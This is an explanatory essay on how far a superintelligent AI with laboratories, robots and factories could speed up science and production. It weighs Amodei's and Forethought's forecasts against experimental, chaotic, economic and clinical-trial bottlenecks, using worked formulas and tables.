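# What a superintelligent AI could achieve with robots, laboratories and factories

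## The claim, its terms and the assumptions behind it

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Several writers have asked what such a system could do if it could also act on the physical world through laboratories, robots and factories. Their best-known answers share a two-part claim.

The first half of the claim is that science would speed up. Large numbers of fast AI researchers would make decades of discoveries in a few years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine to happen in 5 to 10. The second half is that production would speed up. Robots and factories would build more robots and factories, and physical output would double at least once a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025),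 a research note that its authors call rough, estimates that the first doubling of self-copying robots would take around a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

Both halves need more than a computer. An AI can choose an experiment or design a factory, but people or machines still have to grow the cells and pour the concrete. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists lack the data to choose between the theories they already have. A far cleverer theorist might do little better until someone builds a bigger accelerator. Similarly, even the best design for a steelworks produces no steel until someone builds it. Each half also helps the other. Forethought, for example, expects some kinds of research to speed up only after production does, because they have to wait for physical equipment.

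The scenarios describe what would follow if such an AI existed, and a reader can accept them while doubting that anyone will build one soon, or ever. Amodei also sets aside the question of when one will arrive, and counts his 5 to 10 years from when it exists.

### Superintelligence and powerful AI

Amodei uses a narrower term, powerful AI, which he summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. Given a task that takes days or weeks, it works independently and asks for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, which can work alone or together,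 each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

The term superintelligence specifies only a level of ability, across nearly every cognitive task, so a single slow copy would qualify. Amodei's definition covers only most fields, but it also specifies the number of copies and how fast they run, which any estimate of the speed of progress depends on. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking in one calendar year. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may limit the system. For example, a bacterial culture that takes a week to grow would still take a week, regardless of the number of copies.

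Today's systems have part of this. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. By December, they had advanced well beyond that in mathematics. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was on general release, with gains over the June version in coding and multi-step knowledge work, while Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The price in September was $50 per million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of a word, so a million tokens is text on the scale of several novels. Newer models have followed, but the public ones are still far stronger at mathematics and code than at long stretches of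 ordinary professional work. Amodei expects people to keep an advantage in the physical world, among other areas, for a significant time.

### Four grades of physical access

Physical access means the ability to make things happen in the material world. At the lowest level, an AI gives advice and people carry it out. Forethought describes manual workers who wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI can follow their work and advise each of them. This requires people willing to follow the advice, but no robotics.

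At the next level, the AI orders experiments remotely. It sends a protocol and a list of materials to a laboratory over the internet, and staff or machines there do the work and send back the data. Amodei compares the AI in this position to a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a research group and tells graduate students which experiments to run.

The next grade is robots under direct AI control. Amodei uses the example of self-driving cars because an AI without a body could use machines that already exist while it works on better ones. The highest grade is a set of factories that run and expand without people. Forethought doubts that any single robot will copy itself. More plausibly, an array of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the array could produce a second array.

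A superintelligent AI could speed up research a good deal through advice and remote orders alone, but it could not double production year after year that way, because the supply of human workers does not grow that fast.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Much of the argument about production depends on converting growth rates into doubling times. Suppose a quantity starts at Q₀ and grows at a constant rate g per year, compounding continuously. After t years it is Q₀ × e^(gt). Setting e^(gt) equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time, which is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. At 3 percent a year the doubling time is about 23 years, and at 69.3 percent it is one year.

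The last figure, a continuous rate of 69.3 percent a year, doubles a quantity in a year because the gains also grow. What the quantity gains in January is itself growing by February, and over twelve months the total increase reaches 100 percent. At low rates, the continuous rate and the total yearly increase are nearly equal.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million. World output once took centuries to double and has recently taken 20 to 25 years, according to the podcast Hear This Idea (2024). The table compares that pace with two faster ones.

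| Doubling time | Increase per year | Size after ten years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | 1.3 times | 250 years |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 1.4 times | 200 years |
| 2.6 years | 30% | 14 times | 26 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times | 10 years |

The 30 percent row is what Tom Davidson calls explosive growth in a report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Davidson started from a model that David Roodman calibrated to 12,000 years of economic data. Growth has sped up over that period, and the model extrapolates the acceleration to predict explosive growth within a couple of decades. The extrapolation alone is weak support for a forecast because it doesn't identify what would drive the next acceleration, but it is a reason not to treat the present pace of growth as fixed.

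The word "explosion" usually means that the doubling time shrinks, not just that growth is fast. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, the quantity in theory becomes infinite after 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years. No physical quantity does this, but the sum shows why forecasters care so much about whether the growth rate stays constant or keeps rising.

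### Where the idea came from

The production half goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who by 1948 had worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine that carries its own plans seems to need plans of those plans, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using one tape twice. A building unit reads the tape as instructions and makes the new machine, and a copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes the first setting for the design, a lake where an endless supply of ready-made switches, girders and artificial hands drifts about until the machine picks them up. This setting leaves out most of what makes manufacturing hard, and *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, notes that the scheme also left out fuel and self-repair. In 1956 the mathematician Edward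 Moore proposed "artificial living plants" that would use raw materials from air, water and soil instead of ready-made parts. He wanted them to double faster than money does at compound interest, and thought five to ten years and $50–70 million might be enough if all went well. A year later the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse suggested a workshop with enough kinds of machine to make every machine in it, which is closer to what people now have in mind.

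The science half owes most to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a better one. He said an "explosive development in science" would follow, with medicine making giant strides every month. An editor's note objected that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might remain unsolved for a very long time even with excellent machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every such activity can design better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers still treats this form of the argument as basic in *The Singularity*. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) added robots in *The Age of Robots*. He sketched four generations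 of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2040, followed by fully automated companies and then a "seed" colony that would grow on an asteroid using local material. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model, and the doubling time of world output fell from 16 years to 18 months. The predicted dates have held up less well than the reasoning. Good guessed 1978, Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots by 2010, and Hanson cited a projection, with wide uncertainty, that the economy would move to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025.

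### What has to be true

The modern scenarios differ over details and over the order of events, but they lean on much the same assumptions.

1. Machine thinking is cheap and plentiful. Amodei assumes millions of fast copies, and Forethought's estimates take abundant machine labour of the mental kind for granted.
2. AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Forethought expects this to come later than the automation of desk work, partly because office tasks leave documents and screen recordings to learn from, while data on physical tasks are expensive to gather.
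3. Researchers can shorten experiments, get by with fewer, or run many at once. Animal studies take months, and one experiment often needs the result of another. Amodei's optimism leans on his judgement that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology do not depend on each other.
4. Production can copy itself, down to the machine tools and the parts inside them. A plant that assembles robots from bought-in motors and chips can double only as fast as its suppliers do.
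5. Energy and materials keep up. Moore saw one version of the problem in 1956: the energy needed to build a solar-powered machine rises with its mass, while the sunlight it catches rises only with its surface, so he wanted his machines small or very thin.
6. Few necessary tasks stay with people.
7. Owners reinvest the output and governments let them. Goods that people consume build no new factories. Amodei counts nuclear power and supersonic flight among the technologies that worked and that regulation or misplaced fear held back.

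Faster science depends mainly on inexpensive AI reasoning, experiments that can be done in less time, and permission to run them. Science could speed up a great deal even if no factory ever built a copy of itself. Faster production depends on nearly all the assumptions listed.

An assumption can also fail in part, and Hanson's model gives a feel for what that costs. In simplified notation, his growth rate is

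(a + L × h + M × c) / (1 − K − M)

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology (1 percent), h is human population growth (1.5 percent) and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35 percent, a halving every two years). L, M and K are the weights of human labour, computers and all other capital in production. Hanson starts with L = 0.25, M = 0.02 and K = 0.5, and the formula gives growth of 4.3 percent a year. If machines take every job, the weight of human labour moves to computers, so L falls to zero and M rises to 0.27. The top of the fraction then grows, because more of the economy improves at the pace of computers, and the bottom shrinks, so growth rises to 45 percent a year.

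If human labour keeps a fifth of its old weight, perhaps because customers like dealing with people, L is 0.05 and M is 0.22. Output then grows 31 percent a year and doubles every 27 months, which is slower than every 18 months but still much faster than the old 16 years.

Hanson calls his figures conservative, and in one respect they are, because technology in his model improves at a fixed pace regardless of experience. But the figures are also generous, because the model assumes that new machines start work as soon as someone buys them and never wear out. Real factories take a year or two to build, a delay that becomes much more important if the economy is supposed to double every year and a half instead of every 16 years.

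A later review of the economic arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), found that most objections to explosive growth were unlikely to be decisive on their own. It concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. It left open how strictly governments would regulate, how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth, how much economic value superhuman abilities would have, and how quickly automation could spread.

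## How far intelligence can make up for slow experiments

Research alternates between thinking and waiting for results, and a superintelligent AI directly shortens only the thinking. How much this helps varies a lot from task to task. Amodei uses the term "returns to intelligence" for how much faster or better a task gets done when more or better thinking goes into it and everything else stays fixed. The idea comes from economics, where adding more of one input helps only until another runs short, as when an air force hires more pilots but has no planes left for them to fly.

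Amodei thinks how much extra intelligence helps depends on what holds a task back once thinking is abundant, and he lists five such limiting factors. He rejects both the view that a superintelligence would solve every problem within seconds or days and the view that it would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit progress.

1. The outside world has its own speed, which sets the pace of cell cultures, animal studies and experiments that build on one another.
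2. Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
3. Some systems are too complex to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little.
4. People impose constraints. A drug that works still has to go through the clinical trials that the law requires. Amodei assumes an AI that respects such limits.
5. Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. This last limit is still far away. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter estimated that Nvidia's A100 chip uses about ten million times the minimum.

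Limits other than physical laws may loosen over time. Biologists might, for example, replace an animal experiment with a cell culture. An AI could also help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the science so that trials on people become cheaper or less necessary. Amodei therefore expects other factors to limit an AI heavily at first, and the AI to find more and more ways around them. Developing these alternatives also takes time, because researchers have to check a method such as the cell culture against animal experiments before they can rely on it.

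### What faster thinking does to a ten-year project

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much the waiting matters. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. If a share p of the work can go s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

A 10-year project might consist of 4 years of thinking and 6 years of waiting for experiments, so p, the fraction of time spent thinking, is 0.4. If the thinking goes ten times faster, the 4 years shrink to 0.4 and the project takes 6.4 years, a speed-up of 1.56. If the thinking takes no time at all, the project still takes 6 years, a speed-up of 1.67. Even with instant thinking, finishing ten times sooner would require cutting the waiting from 6 years to 1.

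| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 times | 1.66 times | 1.67 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 94% | 6.5 times | 15 times | 17 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The share of time spent thinking varies widely between projects. Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, recalls experiments that needed one hour on the equipment and two working days of thought and analysis. Thinking took 16 of the 17 hours, or 94 percent, so instant thought would have made the work 17 times faster. Instant thought would save little time in protein design. Ryu, in *Toward accelerating DMT cycle with AI*, reports that designing a protein sequence took 10 minutes, while one round of finding and screening nanobodies (small antibody fragments) takes two to three weeks.

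The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, which is a weakness because better thinking can also change which experiments people run and how many they need.

### Ways to shorten the waiting

Suppose the six years of waiting consist of 12 rounds of experiments, each lasting six months. Running four rounds of three months instead would reduce the wait to one year.

Researchers could save some time by dropping experiments whose results they could have predicted from a careful reading of the literature. They can save more by running experiments in parallel. If a question has 4,096 possible answers and each test gives a yes or a no, no method can guarantee the answer in fewer than 12 tests, because a test at best halves the possibilities and 2¹² is 4,096. But a researcher who can design all 12 tests in advance can run them at the same time. Tests have to run one after another only when the design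 of one depends on the result of another.

A researcher can also learn more from each experiment. A test with eight distinguishable outcomes can give as much information as three yes-or-no tests, so four rounds would be enough. New instruments help in the same way. Semafor reported in July 2026 that laboratories can now measure thousands of the proteins in human blood. A good enough simulation can replace some experiments.

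The length of each round of experiments often has more to do with organization than with biology. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a drug company whose premise is that AI will accelerate drug discovery. To save time, it built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. According to Ryu, AstraZeneca wants to cut each cycle of designing, making and testing a molecule from the typical four to six weeks to less than five days.

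Amodei still expects some waiting. He argues that experiments take a certain amount of time, and that some things take a minimum number of attempts to learn because nobody can deduce them.

### Thinkism and the alien message

Two pieces of writing from 2008 take opposite sides on how far thought can replace experiment. In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem will solve it, which he calls "thinkism". He predicts that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He argues that no one can work out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers do not contain enough of the right data. Getting that data takes experiments on living things, which need days, months or years. A simulated cell could run much faster, but someone would still have to test the simulation against real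 cells, at their pace. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he denies that discoveries would come at the speed of thought.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* is a short story about a civilization of unusually bright people. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. The flickering stops after six or seven weeks, having delivered about 4.2 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. The pattern turns out to be a picture of another universe, and a new picture arrives every ten years. The best minds on Earth study the pictures in between, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see. The people in the story represent a fast AI and the slow senders humanity.

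Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence using a webcam to watch an apple fall would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that limits exist. On average, one more bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit that has no correlation with a question doesn't help answer it. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people have achieved. His benchmark is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. It would need infinite computing power, so it doesn't show how close a real machine could get.

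*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, takes the apple claim literally and rejects it. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract. They do attract, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. More video hardly helps, because after the first 20 frames another one adds little information. To detect the force between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram weight, a purpose-built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

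Commenters defended Yudkowsky by arguing that he had only said relativity would be one hypothesis among others, and that its equations may be about as simple as Newton's to a mind that knows the mathematics well. These arguments save the literal claim but make it less significant, because knowing that a theory is possible is much less useful than knowing that it is true. Learning that relativity was true took a century or more of telescope records and observations of an eclipse.

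Kelly and Yudkowsky are closer in principle than they sound. Yudkowsky accepts, in his rule about uncorrelated bits, that no mind can extract an answer that the data do not contain. They disagree about how much information existing data contain, which varies by field.

### Proofs, proteins, drug targets and particles

A mathematical proof needs no experiments. Each step follows from earlier ones, and a computer can check the result. Greater intelligence can therefore speed up nearly all of the work, and Kelly's claim that thought alone does not solve problems is wrong for proofs.

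Protein structure complicates both writers' arguments. As an example of thinkism, Kelly quoted a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours and then orders the proteins by email. Much of that no longer sounds absurd. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence far better than physics models could after decades of work. But, as Zero Shot Press' *The Science Acceleration* points out, AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large and clean archive of known structures, and most fields have nothing like it. Experimenters had spent decades filling that archive. Yudkowsky was right that existing data held much more than people had extracted from them, but somebody had to do the experiments first, as Kelly argued.

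A drug target is the molecule in the body that a medicine acts on. Chang, in *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, gives two examples where reading more papers to choose a target would have gained almost nothing. KRAS is a protein whose mutations drive many cancers, and PCSK9 is a protein that affects cholesterol. Researchers had long known about both, and the delay came from decades of biology and failed chemistry. A more capable designer might have avoided some of the failed chemistry, but people still have to treat patients to find out whether acting on a target helps them.

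In particle physics, Yudkowsky's own rule supports Kelly's view. If two theories predict the same readings at every energy that accelerators have reached, existing data cannot show which is right. Kelly says physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. This is slightly overstated, since smarter physicists might notice something in old data that others had missed, or get the collider built sooner.

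### Chaos and the logarithm of precision

Weather forecasters have good equations and a constant supply of measurements, but their forecasts are useful only up to about 10 days ahead, according to *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019). The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially.

Call the starting error e₀ and suppose that it doubles every d hours. After t hours the error is e₀ × 2^(t/d). If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, it lasts for

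T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

The formula has no term for the forecaster's intelligence. Measuring ten times more precisely adds d × log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doubling times, to how far ahead we can forecast, and the next tenfold improvement adds only the same amount. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours for AI weather models, so a tenfold improvement should add roughly 5 days. Zhang and Emanuel found a gain of up to 5 days by simulating the atmosphere directly.

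Even the logarithm may overstate how much precision extends a forecast. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones, so successive gains in precision add less and less time. If every halving of the error added half as much time as the previous halving, there would be a finite limit to how far ahead we could forecast, even with near-perfect measurement.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simpler case, a ball that bounces between three round disks. The uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so an error the width of an atom reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out that precision anyway.

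AI has improved weather forecasting all the same. An old estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. They attribute this to the training data leaving out fast, small-scale motions, so that a model learns the average effect of these motions on large weather systems but not their rapid error growth. A version of the model Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps stays skilful for 9.3 days, while a version that uses one-hour steps stays skilful for only 2.0 days. The old estimate put the limit in the wrong place, as Yudkowsky would expect, but 9.3 days is no further than the range forecasters already had in 2019.

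There is some evidence that the limit itself lies further out. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts by the AI model GraphCast until each forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent. In a smaller set of forecasts, optimized over a longer period, practical skill lasted 27.5 days. Forecasters can't use the method, because it requires data on the later weather. The same starting conditions also reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, by 21 percent at most. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions, with similar gains. Part of the original improvement therefore probably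 came from compensating for faults in the model, not from describing the atmosphere more accurately.

Chaos limits plans less than it limits predictions. It would stop a superintelligent AI from forecasting the weather for a particular afternoon next year, but not from designing a better battery. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits any intelligence, but that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often remain predictable. Skilled pinball players mostly keep the ball away from places where it bounces unpredictably and aim for ramps that return it to the flippers. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong discussion of the article, a commenter made the same point about AI: asked for a plan, a capable system would choose one that doesn't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

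### If AI goes far beyond the best humans

Some readers thought Amodei's starting assumptions were too cautious. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of his essay objected that he seems to assume a million AIs a bit smarter than the smartest people, and perhaps 100 times faster, for 5 to 10 years. The commenter saw no argument for why progress would stop there, and thought AIs could become radically smarter, faster and more numerous.

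Amodei had already answered this in a footnote to the essay. He thinks powerful AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. AI would keep getting smarter, but experiments, data and other limits would increasingly set the pace of science. Another commenter was unconvinced and asked how anyone could be confident that many times more intellectual labour than civilization has ever spent on any topic could not speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. A third expected humanlike robots alone to make experimentation at least ten times faster than it would be if AI had to work through people.

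For the ten-year project, the footnote is right as long as the 6 years of waiting stay fixed, because going from tenfold to infinite thinking speed then raises the overall speed-up only from 1.56 to 1.67. The footnote is much less convincing if a smarter AI also needs fewer rounds of experiments, which can't be tested without an AI far above human level. Amodei leaves some room for this possibility. He is open to the idea that a thousand years of biological progress could happen in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that a hundred years could happen in one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

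## The argument for a century of medical progress in ten years

Amodei predicts that, once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine will make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100. He calls this roughly tenfold speed-up the "compressed 21st century". His company, Anthropic, would profit from such a system, so he has an interest in people believing the forecast. He has also worked as a biologist, and he describes his predictions as guesses that could easily be wrong.

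His argument runs as follows.

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. Talent limits how often they happen. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and someone could often have made them years earlier. Many began as cheap side projects.
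3. Many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.
4. A much larger supply of talented researchers could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and most of the rest of biology and medicine would follow.

### Is talent what holds discovery back?

Amodei gives no count to support his estimate of one major discovery a year. The result also depends heavily on the share of progress that these discoveries drive. If they drive 50 percent, and everything else continues at today's pace, making them ten times as often would bring total progress to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times today's speed. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of the forecast. Amodei gets the full factor of ten by assuming that everything else speeds up too.

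His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which biologists came across in bacteria in the 1980s and turned into a gene editor about 25 years later, in 2012. But in the 1980s nobody knew what it was for. Genome sequencing later revealed pieces of viral DNA in it, and in 2007 researchers showed that it protects bacteria from viruses. Cleverer scientists might have saved several of those years, but some of the delay came from waiting for sequencing data, so CRISPR is also an example of one discovery depending on another.

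Amodei also mentions the research behind mRNA vaccines, which went without support for years. The researchers already had the idea but lacked money, so more intelligence would have helped only if it had been used to persuade funders or make the work cheaper. Repeated success by the same scientists suggests skill, as Amodei says, but it may also reflect resources, since a scientist with one famous discovery gets more equipment and better students for the next.

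### Ideas are getting harder to find

A bigger difficulty is that research effort has already grown enormously without a matching rise in results. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided research output by effort. For new drugs, they measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. For diseases, they compared the number of published clinical trials with the years of life saved by falling death rates.

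| Field | Period | Research effort | Output per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 5-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |

The result depends partly on the measure. When Bloom and colleagues counted all cancer publications instead of trials alone, output per publication fell by a factor of only 1.2. Counting new drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor improvement. Still, productivity fell in every medical case they examined.

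For drugs, the decline averaged 3.5 percent a year. If this decline comes from using up the easier discoveries and continues through another century's worth of discoveries, the last drugs would each take e^(0.035 × 100), or about 33, times as much effort as a drug takes today. Finding them at ten times today's pace would require about 330 times today's annual effort.

Millions of fast AI researchers could perhaps supply that much thinking. But the effort in the drug figures also includes laboratories, animals and patients, and a 330-fold increase in thinking would not increase those by the same factor. The forecast therefore requires AI to learn much more from each experiment, as well as to have more ideas.

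AI may be able to avoid one cause of the decline. The economist Ben Jones, whose work Bloom and colleagues cite, found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were growing. He argues that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. Copies of an AI would not have to repeat this learning, because each starts with what the original learned. Nobody knows how much of the decline this would reverse.

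### Slow steps in the laboratory

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but argues that many of today's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational. Almost every molecular biology experiment involves cloning, in which researchers copy a piece of DNA, paste it into a loop of DNA and put the loop into living cells. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole process up to a week.

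Growing cells takes up part of that time. The bacterium *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes at best, and human cells divide about once a day. Growing one cell into a billion takes 30 doublings, which is 10 hours for *E. coli* and a month for human cells. McCarty suggests breeding faster bacteria, switching to a salt-marsh species that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or cloning DNA without living cells. He thinks this could shorten an experiment by a day or two. It would help less with experiments that have to use human cells.

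The cost of materials is another constraint. DNA synthesis cost about $20 per base (one letter of the sequence) in 2000 and about 10 cents in 2024, but the price had stopped falling by 2020. A protein with 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 bases, so testing one design costs about $300 in DNA. If an AI designed a million such proteins overnight, the DNA to test them would cost about $300 million. McCarty would like the price to fall another hundredfold.

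Experiments also fail for reasons that are hard to see from a computer. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish.

Even when experiments work, biologists often can't predict the results of the next one. They don't know whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* until they try it. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. McCarty blames this partly on measurement methods, most of which take a single snapshot of a few kinds of molecule. He is hopeful about newer ones such as Live-seq, which draws a tiny sample from a cell without killing it, so researchers can follow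 the same cell over time.

Amodei could accept nearly all of this, since faster microbes and better measurements are the kind of tools he expects AI to invent. But inventing them takes time. If it takes the first three years of a ten-year forecast, seven are left for using them. McCarty's reply also leaves out animal testing and clinical trials, and clinical trials take up most of the time between an idea and a treatment.

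### One drug from target to approval

To develop a drug, researchers first choose a target in the body. Chemists design molecules that act on it, test them in cells and choose a candidate. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says this early work usually takes 2.5 to 4 years. Researchers then run further tests in animals to check whether the candidate is safe enough to give to people.

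Human trials come in three phases. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, they test it on patients to see whether it seems to work, and in Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) gives the 2024 figure as 8.9 years.

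Most drugs fail in clinical development. The success rates below, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Share that succeeds | Drugs entering for each approval |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 15 |
| Phase II | 28% | 7 |
| Phase III | 55% | 2 |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 1.1 |

Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7 percent. The equivalent figure in 2014 was 10.4 percent, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* that phase-by-phase calculations like this one can be biased, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

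Suppose a drug takes 3 years to reach its first human trial and 10 more to reach approval. If AI did all the early work instantly, the drug would arrive after 10 years instead of 13, which is 23 percent sooner.

AI could also save some of the 10 years. Applied Clinical Trials reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. If each of the three phases took that long to fill, recruitment would take four years. Companies also spend time between trials deciding what to do next and preparing for it, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps had grown by three months. An AI could find suitable patients sooner and plan the next trial while the current one is running, but it could not make a patient's lungs or tumour respond faster to a given drug.

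### Fewer failures and shorter trials

If better predictions helped companies choose targets so well that the Phase II success rate doubled from 28 to 56 percent, about 7.5 drugs would have to enter Phase I for each approval, instead of 15. The same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, but each successful medicine would still take 10 years to get through them. Halving the length of trials would bring each successful drug to patients five years earlier, but 14 out of 15 drugs entering Phase I would still fail.

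Patients with a disease can get an effective drug sooner if researchers predict which drug will work or test several at once. If the first promising drug fails after six years of trials and researchers only then start on the second, a correct prediction at the outset saves six years. It saves much less if several companies were already testing other drugs in parallel.

So far, AI seems to have improved the odds of success in the easier, early stage of clinical trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-assisted drugs from small companies had a 75 percent success rate in Phase I, well above that of comparable drugs, but did no better than those drugs in Phase II. The sample is small, and too few of the AI-assisted drugs have reached Phase III to analyse. The pattern makes sense if AI is already good at designing safe,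 predictable molecules but not yet much better at choosing which molecules in the body to target, because a wrong target usually shows up in Phase II.

Amodei expects trials to become much shorter because the drugs will be better. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. He is right that weaker drugs need larger trials. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16 / d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a very strong one with d = 1 needs 16.

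However well a drug works, testing its safety can still take many patients and years. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. If the harm takes two years to develop, researchers have to follow those patients for at least that long to see it.

Amodei's example of a fast approval is the COVID mRNA vaccines, which took nine months and in his view should have taken about two. Because of the pandemic, they had unusually good access to volunteers and money, and a steady supply of infections to count. Still, their speed shows that biology does not require drug development to take ten years. Amodei thinks his forecast would hold if each drug took about one year from start to finish, many drugs were developed in parallel, and each problem got "a few tries".

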